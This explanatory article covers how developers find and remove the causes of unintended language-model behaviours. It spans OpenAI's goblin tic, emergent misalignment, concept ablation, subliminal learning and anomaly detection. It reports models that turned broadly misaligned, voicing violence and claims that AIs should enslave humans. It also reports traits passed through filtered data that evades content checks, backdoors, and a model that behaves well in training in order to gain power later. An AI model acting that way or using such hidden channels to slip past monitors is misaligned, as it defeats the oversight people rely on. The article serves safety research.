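# Correcting AI model behaviours whose underlying cause no human can name

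## What a label does in correcting a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up behaviours in training that their developers never intended. A behaviour here is what an observer can see a model do on some class of inputs, and a cause is whatever produces the behaviour. To correct a behaviour, a developer usually looks for the cause and removes it by deleting training examples, changing a reward or blocking some part of the model's internal processing. These repairs depend on a label, which is a description of the cause, in human terms, that is good enough to identify it in new cases. Sometimes a developer has to deal with a behaviour without a label, because the cause may be undiscovered, foreign to human concepts, or scattered across the model or its training data.

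### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one search for a label from start to finish. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was much alarmed.

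Mentions of creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and this time staff saw that they were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that placed an instruction before the conversation telling the model to be a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then looked at its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and a score rewards the better ones. It compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

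That explained the goblins under the Nerdy instruction, but the model also mentioned them without it. During training, mentions without the instruction had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward favoured the tic, the tic appeared in more of the model's answers, and some of those answers went back into the training data as examples to copy.

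The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed it mentioning goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI added a written instruction as a stopgap. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

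Four things in this episode could be named. The behaviour is the overuse of creature words. Its trigger, the feature of the input that brings it out most strongly, is the Nerdy instruction. Its source in training is the reward, together with the recycled answers. Finally, there must be a representation, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that makes "goblin" the likely next word. OpenAI named the behaviour, the trigger and the source, but reported nothing about the representation.

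Which repairs a developer can make depends on what they can name, and some repairs address more of the problem than others. The Codex instruction acts only on the behaviour, and OpenAI published a short command that lets users remove it and bring back the goblin mentions. Retiring the Nerdy personality removed the trigger. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, still produced more of them than GPT-5.4 had. Only the changes to the reward and the training data address the source, and OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained after those changes. Even a simple word-list filter required someone to identify which words belonged on it. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

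### Activations, directions and features

Finding a representation requires looking at what the model computes. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the next layer takes these activations as input. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model of moderate size, has 48 layers, and each activation contains 5,120 numbers.

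Such a list is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the model varies, so points further along it might come from angrier text or from text in French. The most common way to find a direction is to collect activations on examples with the property and examples without it, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. A probe is a simple classifier or vector that reads one property from activations, for instance by measuring how far along a direction a point lies. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs, then check whether the output changes accordingly.

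There is decent evidence that these directions are more than artefacts of a large space. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared deleting a concept's direction with deleting random directions, across 472 pairings of a concept with a model. Deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while deleting random directions reduced it only as much as chance predicts. The 66.3% average overstates the effect a little, because the comparison excluded pairings where deleting the concept's direction brought no reduction, and those included most of the concepts in two small GPT-2 models.

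Subtracting averages works only for a property that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder avoids that requirement, at least at first. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. The features come without names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common.

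Many unintended habits enter a model during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter takes less computation because it leaves the original weights (the numbers that training sets) fixed and learns a small addition to them. The addition is low-rank, meaning it is the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, a full update has about 26 million numbers to learn, while a rank-1 update has 10,240.

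Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used these tools on a laboratory version of the goblin habit. They made 120 models by fine-tuning two small open models, each time training one of four behaviours, such as using the word "Goblin", under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Before training, they averaged the activations that each prompt produced over 10,000 web texts and measured how far each average was from that of the model's default prompt. Behaviours trained under prompts closer to the default tended to spread further to other prompts. The correlation between distance and narrowness of spread was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

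They then replaced activations in the trained models with those of the untrained originals, one layer at a time. Where the goblin habit had stayed narrow, replacing activations at the system prompt removed much of it. Where it had spread, the activations that mattered were at the short header that opens every assistant reply, whatever the prompt. These results go some way towards naming a representation, but the models had learned the word from direct examples, a cruder lesson than the one learned from OpenAI's reward.

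### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have most often tried such methods on emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

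In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. But they left the cause open, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes it as contested, because the rival accounts rest on different data, models and training set-ups.

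Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and found that stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on how misalignment developed during the training of a 32-billion-parameter coding model. So emergent misalignment is probably less universal than its fame suggests. It has still become a standard test because the behaviour is blatant, easy to reproduce, and hard to explain from the training data alone.

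### The labelled pipeline

Most repairs to a model's internals follow the same routine. Researchers collect candidate features, have a person or another model describe each one, mark the unwanted ones, remove or suppress them, and test the model again.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o at OpenAI using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and kept the roughly 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and selected the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. They interpreted these features only after selecting them, by reading the texts that activated each one and having OpenAI's o3 model write descriptions. The most powerful feature responded to quotations from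 morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Several others were related to sarcasm. Steering the original model toward these features made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from them suppressed the misalignment.

The result holds beyond one company's model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in four open-weight models and found features for jailbreak personas (characters that users have a model play to get around its rules), sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models to near their original rates.

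A computer can collect features, delete them and rerun a test without anyone understanding them, but at the marking step a person, or a model standing in for one, has to read "toxic speech by morally questionable characters" and recognise that it should not be there. This was easier in the GPT-4o study because the fault was known. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already had the misbehaviour, a grader that could detect it and questions that brought it out. When they set the test questions aside and ranked features only by their change on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100. An investigator who did not know the fault would have had to pick them out of that list by reading.

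Blocking the wrong features can make a model worse. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. During fine-tuning, blocking features labelled as artefacts of the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features labelled as related to mortality made them worse. The labels distinguished the features that helped when blocked from those that did harm.

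Concept bottleneck models, an older design used mainly for classifying images, have labels built in from the start. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes them as having two parts. The first turns an input into scores for a set of human-readable concepts, and the second, which is usually simple, computes the answer from those scores alone. An expert can read and correct the scores. The original version needs people to label the concepts in every training example, which is expensive and doesn't protect against a misleading cue that nobody thought to list. Later versions discover their concepts from the data and leave the expert to judge them. For example, a bird specialist can remove "beach" and "grass" from a classifier of bird species.

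Removing the rejected concepts is often not enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the classifier may have relied so heavily on the background that it does poorly without it. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model. They score every training image for the rejected concepts, give more weight to images that don't follow the usual link between background and species, and alter some images to weaken that link further. This raised accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group of images by up to 26% over the original model.

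### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

The fullest version of the pipeline for language models is Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It is meant for developers who want a model to learn the narrow lesson in a dataset without the broad one, and who cannot fix the problem by changing the data. CAFT stops the model from using certain concepts while it learns from the same data.

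CAFT first looks for directions that might represent those concepts, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The activations come from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's replies to ordinary chat prompts. The method doesn't require examples of the bad behaviour. A researcher then reads the texts on which each direction is most active and judges whether the concept is relevant to the task. For the model trained on insecure code, the list of unwanted directions included some that were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.

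The model then goes through fine-tuning with the listed directions deleted from its activations. If h is an activation and v a vector of length 1 pointing along the unwanted direction, the deletion replaces h with

h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that much of v. In two dimensions, for example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2. The formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. Because this happens on every pass during training, anything the model writes along v at that layer is removed before it reaches the next layer, so it can't help fit the examples. Training has to fit them some other way, and the hope is that the easiest other way is the narrow lesson.

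Casademunt and colleagues report ten times fewer misaligned responses in their emergent misalignment tests, with no loss on the training task. The reduction varied with the model and the method. With principal components it was 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B, and with the sparse autoencoder it was smaller in both. A comparison by Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, does show a loss on the training task. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 4.0% misaligned answers after plain fine-tuning, 0.5% after CAFT with principal components and 2.4% after CAFT with the autoencoder. Its score on the insecure-code task fell from 93.9 with plain fine-tuning to 84.8 with principal components and 87.3 with the autoencoder.

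Human judgement helped in these experiments. Directions that researchers chose by reading reduced misalignment more than random directions or the top-ranked ones did. Descriptions written by a model saved time but were not as good.

CAFT also helped with misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but in every training example the stereotyped gender of a profession pointed to the same answer as the grammar. In another, two questions appeared together and the model had to learn which to ignore. On test questions with the cue reversed, ordinary fine-tuning could leave accuracy near zero. Deleting the directions for gender or for the irrelevant topic raised it to nearly 100% in some cases. The sparse autoencoder was the better tool for these tasks. The method failed when a question about subject-verb agreement was paired with one about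 pronouns, and the researchers had trouble isolating features for such closely related grammar.

Having a label does not guarantee a repair without side effects either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small group of directions by having a 14-billion-parameter model process identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Deleting those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random group of the same size changed nothing. But deleting the persona directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

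A model can also relearn a deleted concept by another route. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked training updates along a labelled direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two, which they attributed to the model learning new directions for the same persona.

### Three ways to lack a label

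All of this assumes that somebody can recognise the cause. Recognition can fail for three different reasons, and a failed search looks much the same in each case.

The simplest reason a cause has no name is that nobody has found it yet. From November 2025 until the following spring, nobody at OpenAI knew the cause of the goblin habit, though anyone there would have understood it if told. GPT-5.5 began training before they found it. More searching, or searching in a better place, eventually finds such a cause, but a developer often does not know what to search for. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting a method that removes a direction nobody has labelled.

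A cause may also correspond to no human concept. An investigator can turn a feature up and down, see the behaviour change in response, and still be unable to say what the feature represents. One of the 10 features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o is a mild case. Its description reads "misc. fiction/narration: mixed-genre textual corpus", which would hardly help anyone pick it out in new text. The feature may be a real concept badly described, or the model may divide up its material in a way that people do not. Training data can pose the same difficulty. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible relation to the trait.

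The cause may also be spread over many small contributions, each of which could have a good name. Wang and colleagues profiled the kinds of misbehaviour each fine-tuned model showed, and found that no profile matched those produced by steering with single features. A model trained on bad advice was apparently a mixture of the toxic persona, several sorts of sarcasm and other features that had shifted. OpenAI's goblin story also begins by noting that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour, though in that case one reward stood out. When no single incentive stands out, an investigator can end up with a long, accurate list of labelled causes, none of which is worth removing alone because the behaviour would survive without it.

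## Evidence that some causes have no human name

Failing to find a name for a cause is weak evidence that it has none, since someone else may later describe it in ordinary words. Stronger evidence would be a case where people know exactly what a model learned and which data it learned from, but still cannot identify what in the data caused the learning, and subliminal learning comes close to this.

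### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues describe the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Their main experiment uses two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, in a system prompt that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They have it continue sequences of numbers and discard any answer containing anything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, with ten passes through the data. The student never receives the owl prompt.

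Before this training, the student model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, across 50 wordings of the question. Afterwards it did so more than 60% of the time. The student's preference shifted similarly for all five animals and all five trees in the experiment. Training on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt produced no comparable shift, and training on numbers from teachers with prompts about other animals did not make the student favour owls.

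Misalignment spreads in the same way. The teacher in this test was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed every teacher answer containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher solved school mathematics problems instead, the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though the researchers had discarded 56% of the teacher's output, including every solution with a wrong answer or a faint sign of misalignment.

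Several results suggest that the filters did not miss a hint about the trait. The researchers read through the most frequent answers and found no hint, and a language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the whole dataset in the student's prompt, without any training, did not change its preferences. The best evidence is that students from a different model family did not reliably acquire the trait, since a meaningful hint should affect any capable model. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but those two reportedly started from the same initial weights. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so part of the signal must be in their order.

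### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to any neural network. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce an error, on some task such as preferring owls. Its weights change by εΔ, where ε is a small number. The student then takes one step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs x. If the student's error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the overlap (dot product) between the student's change and Δ is, for small ε, approximately

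2ε × the average over x of Σᵢ (∇fᵢ(x)·Δ)²

Here fᵢ(x) is the model's i-th output, and ∇fᵢ(x)·Δ is the rate at which that output changes as the weights move along Δ. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The overlap between the two steps is zero only if all these rates are zero on the inputs that the student trains on. Otherwise, if the steps are small enough, the student gets better at the teacher's original task without training on it. The proof also covers cross-entropy, the error measure normally used to train language models.

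A toy model illustrates this with two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. The model's owl score is a, and its output on number tasks is 3a + b. Learning to prefer owls raises the teacher's a to ε, which also raises its number output to 3ε. A student that starts from zero and imitates this output will increase both weights, but a will rise three times as fast because it has three times the influence on the output. The student's owl score therefore rises even though its training never involved owls. The shared starting point matters because a student that started at a = 1 and b = 0 would output 3, well above 3ε, so imitation would lower a whatever the teacher had learned.

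The theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers only a single step on the teacher's full output probabilities. The experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text, and Cloud and colleagues leave open exactly when the effect should persist under those conditions. They also found the effect in a very different network, a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the classifier 50 extra outputs that stood for nothing, trained a teacher to recognise digits, and trained a student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student could then recognise digits with high accuracy, although its training had included no digits or digit labels.

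In all these experiments the trait or skill has an ordinary name, but the property of the data that carries it does not. Nobody can read through 10,000 rows of numbers and pick out the property that stands for "owl". In the digit experiment, the carrier had no meaning to begin with.

### What carries the trait

One proposed explanation would make the carrier easy to name. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues attribute the effect to token entanglement. A model has far more tokens than dimensions in which to represent them, so raising the probability of one token can also raise the probability of an unrelated one. A student model that learns to write certain numbers more often would therefore also become more likely to write "owl". If this explanation is right, a developer could list the numbers that are entangled with each animal and filter them out.

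The evidence for this is mixed. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that entanglement contributes to transfer through number sequences but is not the main route. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared several predictors of which traits a student would acquire, in 12 settings with one Qwen model. A measure based on the ten most entangled tokens correlated with actual transfer at between −0.13 and 0.44. There is also some confusion about what entanglement is. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that an animal and a number may rise and fall together in a model's output, or have similar output vectors, without one controlling the other.

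Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transfers when training uses only tokens not entangled with it. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would produce different next tokens. The effect disappeared when they ignored those positions during training. This shows where the signal is, but not how a slightly unusual digit leads to a preference for owls.

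Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for subliminal learning. They measured the average change that a trait prompt makes to a model's activations, as a single vector. When they deleted this vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote its numbers, the numbers almost entirely stopped passing on the trait. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the numbers passed on the trait. Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a direction closely aligned with the vector. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the trait behaviour.

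This account also explains some of the failures to transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to the original Qwen model had no effect on its stated preferences, and none of the four transferred. Zhao and Zhong's results also support this account. The effect of adding a teacher's vector to the untrained student correlated with what the student later learned, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81.

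A student model will also learn a random vector if its teacher is steered with one while writing the training text. The student's activations shift, but no recognisable trait appears. A model can therefore acquire an internal cause that has no human meaning, at least when a researcher has introduced one.

Individual training examples show very little of the trait they pass on. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each number sequence by how much more probable it was under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. A sequence's score barely predicted the effect of training on that sequence alone, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They then grouped sequences by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and the student's movement towards the trait was much higher,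 between 0.77 and 0.85. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) similarly treats the student's task as recovering a vector from very noisy measurements, which would explain why demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning occurs only under some training settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, peaks at a middle rank and vanishes when training updates all the weights. With wolves as the trait, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of answers before training, compared with 9.1% after training at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256.

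The system prompt matters as much. The rank-32 student, trained under Qwen's default prompt, had a rate of only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. A rank-8 student trained and tested with a ChatGPT prompt reached 97.9%.

Calling subliminal learning an artifact may be too dismissive, because developers use LoRA widely and OpenAI does not disclose how the fine-tuning service behind the original results works. Some apparent failures to produce the effect also depend on the training procedure. Llama-3 models show little subliminal learning under the usual procedure, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it appears once training more closely resembles learning a new system prompt. The effect is real but narrow, and nobody has shown that it accounts for an unwanted behaviour in a deployed model.

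The carrier may also have a name after all. Liu and colleagues' score amounts to a description of it, as sequences that this model is more likely to write after a prompt to love owls. For Qwen, the highest-scoring sequences transferred the trait most strongly, though the pattern was much weaker for Llama. But a person can't apply this description by reading the numbers. They have to run the model and know the trait, and an investigator with an unexplained fault doesn't know the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, avoid the need to know it by looking for what the weight changes from several datasets have in common.

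Even the name of the teacher's trait can be a poor guide to what the student learns. For example, a teacher with a prompt about emerald can raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of the 900 cases that Zhao and Zhong examined, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Someone who tested only for the teacher's trait could easily underestimate what the student picked up.

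### Patterns in images that people cannot see

The same question arose some years earlier with image classifiers. Their best-known weakness is the adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such examples are partly due to non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data that help to predict the correct answer but that people do not perceive.

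Cloud and colleagues note that non-robust features work across models with different starting points, whereas the signal in subliminal learning's number sequences mostly works within one model family. If many separately trained models pick up a pattern, it is probably a property of the images, and people might be able to describe it with better instruments. A pattern that works for only one set of weights is largely a property of that model, and there may be little else to say about it.

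### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines have concepts for which people have no words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect even a shared word such as "sentiment" to cover somewhat different things for each. Their best examples come from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and people have yet to work out the general idea behind it. In chess, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that had no name and were new to human players, and then taught them to four top grandmasters.

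Hewitt and colleagues take a milder position than their title suggests. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, if the description can be long and cumbersome, but they argue that people can't do much with such a description. For example, someone without the word "house" could describe a house every time, but would have trouble forming the concept of a houseboat.

They argue more firmly against the view that larger models will converge on human concepts. They say that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that a system that outperforms people must be doing something people do not yet know how to do. This is persuasive for Go, but it is less obvious that the concepts behind superhuman play resemble whatever causes a model's bad habits.

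Their remedy is to teach the model a new word. Every token enters a language model as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method adds a new token w, whose embedding E starts out random or as a copy of an existing one. The researchers then collect prompts x that contain w, each with a preferred answer y⁺ that shows the concept and a rejected answer y⁻ that does not. Training looks for the E that minimises the average of

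L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where L is a loss that falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Only E changes and the rest of the model stays fixed, so a prompt without the new word gets exactly the response it would have got before.

In their first demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues told Google's Gemma model to ensure that an answer was, for example, 600 to 1,000 words long, and it never succeeded on the test instructions. When they replaced "ensure" with a trained word, many more answers were the requested length. They trained a second word for diversity and tested it by having Gemma repeatedly guess a number between 1 and 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of hitting the right number within 10 tries, but Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The second word made its guesses much more varied and raised that chance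 considerably.

Both of these words taught the model a human concept. Only one experiment tried to give humans a word for a concept of the model's, and its result is modest. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in the new word's sense, Gemma wrote effusive prose that scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. It once refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds when asked for the opposite, and its average score for those requests was 3.2.

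The word let people refer to Gemma's standard before they understood it, but they still had to read the answers to find out what the word meant. The method also needs pairs of answers that differ in the concept, so to use it on an unexplained fault, a developer would need a way to tell faulty answers from sound ones.

### Features that resist description

A more direct approach is to count the sparse autoencoder features that nobody can describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to assess all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the researchers could see 20 texts that activated it and three machine-written explanations. They each classed between 45% and 51% of the features as well explained. They classed most of the rest, between 7,123 and 7,613 features depending on the researcher, as noisy, meaning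 that the activating texts had no coherent pattern.

These totals are rough. In about two hours, each researcher reached a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. Kim and colleagues checked both kinds of verdict against 233 more careful verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29, though the 233 included many hard cases. Only 18% to 24% of the features judged by hand were noisy, but those features aren't a fair sample either, because the software had selected them for being typical or ambiguous.

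In some cases a name existed, but the explanation left out a spelling pattern or a topic that the texts shared. People also missed names. One researcher rejected the explanation "missing" for a feature after finding few matches in its texts, but accepted it after a second look showed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the idea.

Another kind of fault appears only when someone compares two features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another was active on "state". Each had an accurate explanation, but comparing them showed that the first feature covered words beginning with "sta" except "state", a division that matches no concept. The researchers found only 18 to 57 features with this fault, but a test that scores features one at a time will miss them all. A developer who relied on the label and blocked the first feature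 would leave "state" untouched.

A label can also fit the activating texts but poorly predict the feature's effect on the model's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* by repeating some of Anthropic's best-known autoencoder experiments on Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes, and the coffee feature in the title evidently responds to more than its label suggests.

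An autoencoder feature that nobody can describe may mix parts of several ordinary concepts rather than represent one that humans lack. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many features it will have, and those features reproduce the model's activations only approximately. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that each feature matches one thing the model uses. Kim and colleagues favour this explanation and attribute most of the failures to the autoencoder rather than to the models that wrote the feature descriptions.

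Hewitt and colleagues are more open to the idea that some causes have no human name. They discuss attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model's answer. People sometimes cannot tell the maps of a trained network from those of an untrained one. The maps may be worthless, or people may lack the concepts to read them.

Retraining the autoencoder with a different number of features would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the noise comes from the autoencoder, the new one should split many of the noisy features into parts that people can describe. An alien concept should reappear in the new autoencoder and affect the model's behaviour consistently, but people should still be unable to describe it. Kim and colleagues recommend retraining to fix noisy features, but they did not try it.

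## Detecting unusual internal processing without describing it

A developer who cannot describe a cause may still be able to notice when it is affecting a model's behaviour. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a way to do this in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and an AI model is excellent at predicting what they will show over the next hour. The owner cares about the diamond, but the model predicts only the pictures. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the pictures look the same as if nobody had touched the diamond.

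Christiano's proposal starts from a set of cases in which the diamond stayed in the vault. In these cases, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because its computation represents an object that stays in place and reflects light into the cameras, which is the normal reason. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, the owner asks whether it does so for the normal reason. The owner does not need to have anticipated fakes or tampering, or to be able to describe what the model computes when they occur.

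Mechanistic anomaly detection scores how unusually a model processes a new input, compared with a trusted set of inputs on which the developer is confident that the model works normally. The developer flags any input whose score passes some threshold. This differs from looking for odd inputs, because a model may process a strange input in the ordinary way or a harmless-looking one in a strange way. For example, a model may write the same wrong answer for a character in a story either because it lacks the right answer or because it represents the character as ignorant.

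ARC wants the score to measure how much of an output the normal reasons explain, but acknowledges it has no adequate definition of "explain". Existing detectors use cruder, statistical signs that the model is processing an input differently from the trusted ones.

It is also unclear how different a reason must be to count as anomalous. If a robber attacks with a drill that appears nowhere in the trusted set and the vault holds, the diamond is safe for a partly new reason. A strict detector would raise an alarm, but a lenient one might miss a real theft. The same difficulty arises with a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. When it misbehaves, it is arguably acting for the same reason as before. ARC hopes a detector could still distinguish the two cases, because the model's answers in training vary with its beliefs about the world, while its later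 answers vary with its strategy.

Researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors, as ARC recommended. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers can deliberately train one into a model, which gives the model two distinct mechanisms and lets the researchers know which one each input uses. ARC expects this test to be far easier than looking for a backdoor without ever seeing a triggered input.

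### Distance from normal activations

Most detectors start from activations. A developer runs the model on the trusted set and records the activations at some layer, which form a cloud of points. The detector then measures how far outside this cloud a new input's activations lie. Ordinary distance from the centre is a poor measure because the cloud is usually more spread out in some directions than others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for these differences in spread.

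Let μ be the average of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the dimensions vary independently, the formula divides the squared deviation in each dimension by that dimension's variance and adds up the results. For example, if two dimensions have their centre at (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17, while (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4. The point (4, 0) is farther from the centre in ordinary distance, at 4 compared with about 2.8, but it is only two standard deviations out in a dimension where trusted points vary a lot. The formula gives (2, 2) a larger distance because it is four standard deviations out in the dimension where trusted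 points hardly vary.

Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

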